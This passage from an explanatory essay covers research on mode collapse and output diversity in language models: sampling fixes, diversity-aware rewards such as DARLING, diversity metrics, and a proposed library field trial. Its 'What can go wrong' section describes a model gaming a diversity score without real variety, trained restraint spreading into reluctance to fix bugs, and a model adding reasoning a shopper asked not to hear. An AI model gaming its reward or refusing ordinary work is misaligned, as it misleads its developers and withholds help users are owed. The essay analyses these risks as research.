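Raising the temperature can undo some of this sharpening when the answer is a single word. At a temperature of 2, the trained probabilities of the three names would become 61%, 21% and 18%.

Temperature affects every word in a story or metaphor, even where only one word makes sense. Suppose the right next word has a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the right word's probability falls to about 9%. When Wenger and Kenett raised the temperature, their models' answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models kept giving answers with similar meanings even at high temperatures.

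Some software prevents gibberish by discarding unlikely tokens before each draw. Jiang and colleagues tried a version called min-p at a temperature of 2, and 61% of the pairs they compared still had a similarity above 0.8. They originally concluded that developers needed to train models differently. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about the others, especially since human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues treat training as part of the solution.

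### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called *Verbalized Sampling*. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a range of jokes gets a typical range, which is varied. The user can increase variety further by asking only for answers with a probability below 10%.

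In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and larger models gained more from it. When asked to name an American state, models kept answering California or Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the states probabilities roughly in proportion to how often their names appear in a large collection of web text.

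It is less clear that the probabilities themselves help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for all the answers. When the models could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84% with Verbalized Sampling. Llama 8B covered 89% and 90%, respectively. Most of the benefit may come from asking for several answers.

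Other changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried variations such as telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers clear enough to classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered around digital technology.

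Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or sampling alone can't solve the problem, because the reasoning model's answers stayed just as uniform when they stopped it from reasoning first. That rules out turning off reasoning as an easy fix, but they didn't test Verbalized Sampling. An assistant could privately write five names, have ordinary software draw one, and show the parent only the result. This takes extra computing for every request, which a model that already gave varied answers wouldn't need.

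### Why the reward has to cover a group of answers

Most reinforcement learning scores each answer separately. If Elara scores 1.0 and Otto 0.8, a model that always suggests Elara averages 1.0, and any mix of the two averages less. Each score is based on one parent's conversation, in which Elara is a fine suggestion, and doesn't account for the 999 other parents getting the same one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this pressure towards a single answer comes from the training goal itself, and that the penalty for moving away from the base model only works against it.

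The paper's remedy is to divide each answer's reward by the probability that the model gives that answer. This reduces the reward for common answers, so the model learns to give each answer with a probability proportional to its original reward. For the three names, the probabilities would be 38%, 31% and 31%. The model's probability for an answer stands in for the share of users who receive it, since a name with a probability of 83% will go to about 830 of the thousand parents.

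This works well for single words but less well for longer answers. A model can express the idea that time is a river in millions of ways, so each exact sentence is improbable even if the idea is very common. A better method has to recognize when two answers mean the same thing.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. A second model decides which of them are equivalent, and software calculates each answer's reward:

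reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose four of the eight answers are Elara, two are Otto and two are Elowen. Each Elara differs from four of the other seven answers and gets a reward of 1.0 × 4/7, or 0.57. Each Otto differs from six and gets 0.8 × 6/7, or 0.69. Training therefore makes Otto more likely, even though raters prefer Elara. If the group is large and we ignore the penalty, the rewards are equal when about 43% of answers are Elara and about 29% are each of the other two names.

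The eight answers act as a small sample of what different users would receive. After training, ordinary sampling leads the assistant to suggest different names to different parents, so it doesn't need a record of its other conversations.

Li and colleagues tested DARLING on two Llama models, and the table gives results for the smaller one. The first column shows how many meaningfully different answers the model gave to repeated requests, and the second shows how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to those in a standard set.

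| Further training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Extra reward for improbable answers | 3.53 | 45.6% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Rewarding only quality removed more than half the variety. DARLING kept all of it and produced better answers, perhaps because the model tried more approaches during training. The larger model showed the same pattern, with 2.31 different answers under the quality-only reward and 4.26 under DARLING. On competition mathematics, DARLING made models more likely to solve a problem both on the first attempt and within several attempts.

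DivPO instead uses preference pairs. From a group of answers to the same request, it takes the most unusual of the good ones as the preferred answer and the least unusual as the rejected one. Here it preserved more variety than the quality-only reward but lost some quality. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several related methods, including one that explicitly rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

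For some requests, a developer knows how often each answer should appear. A model asked to roll an imaginary die should output "four" a sixth of the time. A single roll can't show whether the die is fair, but a set of training examples can contain each answer in the right proportion. If a sixth of the examples end in "four", the model predicts them best by giving "four" a probability of one in six. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that this kind of training can bring a model's variety closer to a target, whether it starts too low or too high. Some models were too varied before training, so adding variety isn't always the right correction.

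### Where variety is an error

Using DARLING's reward for every request could make some answers worse. Suppose seven of eight answers give the correct drug dose and have a quality of 1.0, while the eighth is vague and the quality model scores it 0.3. Each correct answer differs from only one of the other seven, so it earns 0.14. The vague answer differs from all seven and earns 0.3, so training would favour it.

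A developer therefore has to decide which requests should have varied answers and what should vary. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight kinds:

| Kind of request | Example | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
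| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | The result |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Facts about the world | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, form and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

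Jain and colleagues use the list to improve prompts. The model first identifies the kind of request, then gets an instruction for that kind. For a mathematics problem, the instruction asks for different methods and says there is only one correct answer. These prompts increased variety where it was useful and left it low elsewhere.

The list also helps models judge whether two answers differ meaningfully. Eleven people judged which of 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. Models that judged the same pairs using the list had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. The study was small, with 15 pairs for each kind of request, and left out mathematics problems.

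A developer could use the same list in training, by removing the diversity term when there is one correct answer and otherwise rewarding only the kind of difference that suits the request. But the list sorts requests by how easily someone can check the answer, not by how much harm a bad answer could do. "Advice" covers both choosing a Mother's Day gift and deciding whether to leave a job, so the draft clause's conditions would still have to apply.

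### What can go wrong

**Post-training can make a model's wording more varied while its meanings become more alike.** Karouzos and colleagues scored stories for variety in both wording and meaning. From the base version of Olmo 3 to the finished reasoning model, the score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who rewarded varied wording could make this worse.

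DARLING measures differences in meaning, but even that can miss what users care about. In an example from Li and colleagues, a shopper wants the name of one website for a leather wallet. Before the extra training, the larger Llama model gave Amazon in all four answers. Afterwards it gave Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but both would send the shopper to the same website. All four of the later answers also included a paragraph of reasons, although the shopper had asked not to hear the model's "whole thought process".

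**Restoring variety may reduce accuracy.** Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of mistakes. On a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the lost variety to a narrower range of correct programs, and the rest to the model making fewer errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers. Restoring the base model's full variety would therefore reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others.

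Quality can also suffer in tasks with no wrong answers, such as story writing. Judges preferred stories from the two fully trained versions of Olmo 3 over those from the base model more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories, but judges preferred their stories over the base model's only about half the time.

**A model may learn to raise its diversity score without giving more varied answers.** Reinforcement learning encourages whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. If the judge treats two answers as different because one mentions the weather, a model could learn to mention the weather. Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts show that a score can diverge from real variety even without training. The poet prompt greatly increased the spread of the embeddings, but the share of answers that the labelling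 model couldn't assign to any idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% for the strongest prompts. Training a model to increase that spread might therefore make its metaphors vaguer.

DARLING's results need some caution for the same reason. The model that judged differences during training learned from the same human labels as the model that counted different answers in the final test. In Jain and colleagues' study, the final test's model had a correlation of only 0.60 with people's judgments. Some of DARLING's gain may therefore come from what the two models have in common, but probably not all of it, because the DARLING-trained models also did better in a separate creative writing test with a different judge.

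**Training a model to hold back on some requests might affect how it handles others.** A company could train a model to give algebra students hints instead of solutions, and find that it also becomes reluctant to fix a bug. Askell and colleagues raise a similar worry about a model trained to always recommend professional help.

The experiments above offer indirect evidence that habits can spread. Olmo 3's reasoning model learned to imitate worked reasoning from two other models, and its variety fell on all 15 tasks. It fell by 78% on a set of conversations about values and contested topics. Good habits can spread too, since DARLING improved models' creative writing even though Li and colleagues didn't specifically train them on it. But a single food metaphor had no lasting effect, even on the topic it was about. Habits seem more likely to spread when the examples are numerous and fit what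 the model already tends to do.

None of these experiments trained a model to hold back answers, so they can't show how far that habit would spread to other requests. A company could reduce the risk by including training examples where the model should answer at once, such as when a student has finished an exercise and wants to check the solution. It could also test whether the training made the model slower to answer by asking for bug fixes and drug doses before and after.

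## How can one measure whether it works?

A test has to measure three things separately: the model's answers, the choices people make, and what people and groups gain or lose. An assistant could suggest a different baby name to each of a thousand parents, and they might all still choose Elara. Or they might choose more varied names but like them less.

Most research measures only the AI's answers, which are easy to collect but a poor guide to their effects on people. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and found that their vocabulary had widened, the opposite of what studies of raw model output would suggest. This is probably because researchers adopt AI tools unevenly and edit the output. However, a wider vocabulary doesn't guarantee a wider range of ideas, as Moon and colleagues found with college applications.

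### Entropy and the effective number of options

Suppose an assistant suggests one name to each of 100 parents. Seventy get Elara, and ten each get Otto, Elowen and Marcus. A simple count gives four names, which overstates the variety because most parents got the same one. *Shannon entropy* takes the shares into account:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of parents who got the first name, p₂ the share who got the second, and so on. Entropy measures how uncertain you would be about the name a randomly chosen parent got. It is 0 if everyone gets the same name and about 0.94 in this example.

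Entropy is hard to interpret because it doesn't rise in proportion to variety. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but its entropy is only a third higher (4 bits instead of 3). The solution is to ask how many equally common options would have the same entropy, which gives the effective number of options:

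effective number = e^H = e^0.94 ≈ 2.6

If each name had gone to 25 parents, the effective number would be 4.

The earlier figure of about fourteen names in AI-written stories comes from a related formula, which divides one by the chance that two randomly chosen people make the same choice. In this example that chance is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%, so the effective number is 1.9. This formula gives more weight to common options, so it suits a worry about several Elaras in one class. The entropy version is better when rare choices matter too, as they do for exploration. Researchers should pick one before they see the results.

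They also need to collect enough answers. If a model suggests only four names, 100 requests will probably reveal them all, but if it can suggest a thousand, 100 requests will reveal only a small part of its range. Comparing the two models after the same number of requests understates the difference. Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much each sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 parents got a name that nobody else in the sample got, the next parent has roughly a 20% chance of getting a name not yet seen. They then trim the more complete samples until all of them miss about the same share.

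A simpler measure is coverage, which *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the portion of all valid answers that a system gives. A model that only ever names five of the 50 American states covers 10% of them. Coverage ignores how often each answer appears, and it only works when someone can list every valid answer, which nobody can do for a question like what to name a baby.

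### Variety within lists and between people

When each parent gets a list of five names, researchers have to measure the variety within lists separately from the variety between people. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the species in one forest with those in a whole region, and they relate the two kinds of variety by multiplication:

total = within × between

To calculate the total, you pool everyone's lists and find the effective number of names. For the variety within lists, you average the entropies of the individual lists and convert the average to an effective number. Dividing the total by this number gives the between factor. Here are the results for four people with five names each:

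| Names on the four lists | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same five for everyone | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Two shared by everyone, three unique to each person | 5 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| No names in common | 5 | 4 | 20 |

If a company measured only the variety within each list, all three assistants would score 5. The between factor is 1 when all the lists are identical and equals the number of people when no lists overlap, so it is easiest to compare across groups of the same size.

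Converting to effective numbers matters here too. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 different ones in Indonesia. Dividing the average entropy of the two countries by their pooled entropy gives 85%, as if they shared most of their birds. With effective numbers the result is 50/100, or 50%, the lowest possible value for two communities of equal weight.

Some difference between groups is always due to chance. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) took answers that a model had given under identical conditions and randomly split them into two halves. About 30% of the types of opinion in one half had no close match in the other. A company that found a 30% difference between two groups of users could mistake it for an effect of its new assistant, so it should first measure the difference between random halves of one group and count only what exceeds that.

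The same calculation works for choices. If each parent picks one name, the within number is 1 and all the variety is between people. For books that people borrow over a year, the within number measures how varied each reader's books are, and the between factor measures how much the books differ between readers.

### Measuring variety in longer texts

For stories and essays, the most common measure is the average embedding similarity of all the pairs in a group:

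mean similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs / number of pairs

In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, each model wrote ten answers to a prompt, which gives 45 pairs to compare. Comparing one model's ten answers with another's gives 100 more pairs and shows how much the two models differ. Yao prefers the average difference between pairs for comparing groups of different sizes because, unlike a count of different ideas, it doesn't rise with group size alone.

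The average distance between suggestions doesn't measure how many different ideas there are, however. Suppose a model suggests four films, which we place on a scale from 0 (silly) to 1 (serious). If the films are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average distance between any two is 0.56. If the model instead suggests the silliest film twice and the most serious one twice, the average rises to 0.67, although there are now only two different films. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) proposes that a reliable measure should never reward duplicates like this. Liu and Shu showed that embedding similarity also depends on the length of the texts, so researchers should compare texts of similar length.

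*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) directly counts the different answers a model gives to the same request. It uses 1,100 requests, most of them from real ChatGPT conversations, that should produce varied answers. A model answers each request ten times, and a classifier sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong in different groups if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The number of groups is the model's score for distinct answers.

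This is closer to what users care about, but it depends on a classifier that agreed with human labels only about 79% of the time. If the classifier wrongly separated equivalent answers one time in five, and its errors were independent, it would find at least two "different" answers among ten versions of the same one 87% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that its judgements barely correlated with people's (0.13) on questions with several correct answers, although they tested only 15 pairs of that kind. The benchmark also defines two stories with the same plot but different character names as equivalent, so it wouldn't detect a model that names every heroine Elara.

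A second NoveltyBench score adds quality. It imagines a user who looks at one answer after another and has an 80% chance of continuing each time:

utility = 0.224 × (u₁ + 0.8 u₂ + 0.8² u₃ + … + 0.8⁹ u₁₀)

u₁ is the quality of the first answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and any repeated answer counts as 0. The factor 0.224 makes the maximum score 10. The smallest Llama model in the test gave the most distinct answers, 6.7 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.8. A small Gemma model gave 5.7 distinct answers with a utility of 4.6.

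A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 on this measure, while one that gives ten different answers of quality 3 scores 3.0. This ranking may suit someone browsing for names, but it is wrong for someone who will read one answer and act on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test how much variety users want. Eight of the researchers each named a different car as the best to buy in 2023, whereas GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published examples. A user might reasonably prefer GPT-4o's consistency.

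Another measure, the *diversity growth rate*, shows how much variety each extra text adds to a collection. Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, developed it for a study of 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each extra human essay added more than each extra GPT-4 essay. Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, show how the calculation worked in an early version with about 600 essays. They repeatedly pooled between 2 and 34 essays, measured how far apart in meaning the words in the pool were, and subtracted the average score of a single essay. They then fitted a line:

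added variety = a + b × ln(number of essays)

The growth rate, slope b, was 0.59 for a random sample of applicants and 0.04 for GPT-4, on a scale where single essays scored about 830. Single essays from the two groups differed by only about three points, so comparing essays one at a time would have missed most of the difference.

The growth rate doesn't count new ideas, because the underlying score is an average and levels off as the pool grows, even if the thirtieth essay is as original as the second. It also doesn't measure quality, since an essay of random words would add plenty of variety.

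*LLM Review* (2026) cautions that wider spread may reflect randomness rather than better writing, so every diversity score should be reported with a quality score. One way to combine the two is to count only the distinct answers that are good enough. If an assistant gives 100 parents 60 different names and 25 of those names are unusable, its score is 35. Researchers should also report how many people got a bad answer, because a good average can hide them.

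### A field trial

Researchers would need to run a field trial to find out what happens to people. Library books would be a better subject than baby names because readers choose often, a bad choice does little harm, and the library already records what they borrow. Parents choose few names and take years to learn how well they chose. Researchers could learn little from the results about careers or medical treatment, but a low-risk trial is a sensible place to start.

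Suppose 192 library branches in different towns add an assistant to their app. Chance decides which of three versions each branch gets, with 64 branches for each:

- The *ordinary* assistant suggests the books it judges best for the reader.
- The *varied* assistant draws at random from books it judges about equally good for the reader.
- The *think-first* assistant asks what the reader has in mind, then makes the same suggestions as the ordinary one would. Readers can skip the question.

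Assigning whole towns to each assistant is harder than randomizing individual readers, but it keeps most word-of-mouth recommendations within one group. If individuals were randomized, a reader with the varied assistant might find a wonderful novel and recommend it to a neighbour with the ordinary one. Both would gain, so comparing them would show no benefit. Shiiku (2025) describes a laboratory version of the same idea, in which hundreds of people and AI systems pass stories through artificial social networks so that researchers can follow how ideas spread and change.

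The trial needs many branches because diversity between people is a property of a group, so each branch supplies only one measurement, whether it has 200 readers or 20,000. With 64 branches per version, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference (d = 0.5) between two versions. If the difference were larger (d = 1), they would need only 17 per version. If researchers also measure each branch's variety beforehand, and those scores correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them roughly halves the number of branches needed.

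The researchers could collect records for six months before the assistant arrives and for a year afterwards. The earlier records would also show whether the ordinary assistant reduces variety at all, although reading habits may change for other reasons. In a further three months, every branch would have the ordinary assistant, to see whether any effects last. Besides the variety of borrowing, they would record:

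- **Satisfaction:** how readers rate each book when they return it.
- **Regret**, in the everyday sense: whether readers would make the same choice again, asked a month later.
- **Reversals:** how often readers return a book within two days or switch the assistant off.
- **Discoveries:** how many books that nobody at the branch had borrowed for two years later find at least five readers who like them and didn't get the suggestion from the assistant.

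Waiting times matter too, because a branch may have only two copies of a popular novel. If readers spread their choices across more titles, they may all get their books sooner, a group benefit that wouldn't show up in any single reader's rating.

The analysis should include everyone at a branch, even people who stop using the assistant. If the think-first version drives away impatient readers, those who remain may be unusually happy with it. Borrowing records help because they continue even when people stop answering surveys, as many of Levitt's coin-tossers did.

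Jo and Raghavan chose a set of diversity measures in advance because they thought no single measure fully captured diversity. The library researchers should do the same and name one as the main measure. With ten unrelated measures and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

### How to tell exploration from noise

Borrowing becomes more varied if readers learn about new authors, but also if the assistant just hands out odd books. The effective number of titles could be identical in both cases, so researchers have to look at what readers do next to tell them apart.

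Suppose 100 readers try an unfamiliar author, and 40 of them enjoy the book. If 20 of those 40 (50%) later borrow another book by the author, compared with 6 of the other 60 (10%), then whether they enjoyed the first book has clearly influenced their choices. If 30% of both groups borrow another, nobody seems to have used what they learned from trying the first.

Later choices also have to improve by enough to make up for the worse ones during the trials. Suppose ratings in the ordinary branches average 7.0 out of 10 all year. In the varied branches they average 6.8 for the first three months, while readers try unfamiliar books, and 7.1 for the next nine. If people borrow at a steady rate, the early loss is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the later gain is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so exploration has produced a net gain. If ratings only return to 7.0, the early loss is never made up.

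If ratings instead rise immediately and then stay level, the most likely explanation is that varied suggestions suit different tastes better. That would be a good reason to keep the varied assistant, but it wouldn't be evidence of exploration.

To test whether readers learn from one another, researchers could show other readers' ratings in half of the branches with each version. If varied suggestions lead to better choices later only where readers can see the ratings, the benefit probably comes from sharing results. The ordinary branches need the same split because ratings may help people choose even without varied suggestions. Detecting such a combined effect takes about four times as many branches as detecting a simple difference of the same size, so a trial with 192 branches might provide only weak evidence.

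The final three months, when everyone has the ordinary assistant, provide another check. Many of the Tube commuters who found a better route kept using it after the strike. If readers in the varied branches likewise keep choosing books they like better, they have probably learned something. If their borrowing immediately looks like everyone else's, the variety came from the software.

### What would count against the behaviour?

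The researchers should write down before the trial which results would lead them to abandon a version. Any of these would be a good reason:

- The varied assistant's suggestions differ more between readers, but the books they borrow don't.
- Borrowing becomes more varied, but ratings are still lower at the end of the year and the branches have made no more discoveries than the ordinary ones.
- Regret or reversals rise sharply among one group, such as children or people with little borrowing history, even if the average reader is better off.
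- Readers often skip the think-first question or switch the assistant off, and those who answer choose no differently.

If borrowing in the ordinary branches stays as varied as it was before the assistant was introduced, there is no lost variety to restore. That would count against the whole project, at least for library books, though the varied version could still be worth keeping if readers liked it better.

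A result may not be statistically significant because the varied assistant has little effect or because the trial was too small. Suppose the researchers decide beforehand that a rise of less than 5% in the effective number of titles isn't worth having. If the confidence interval runs from −10% to +30%, the assistant might still be useful, but the trial was too small to tell. If it runs from −2% to +3%, they can conclude that the assistant doesn't make borrowing varied enough to matter.
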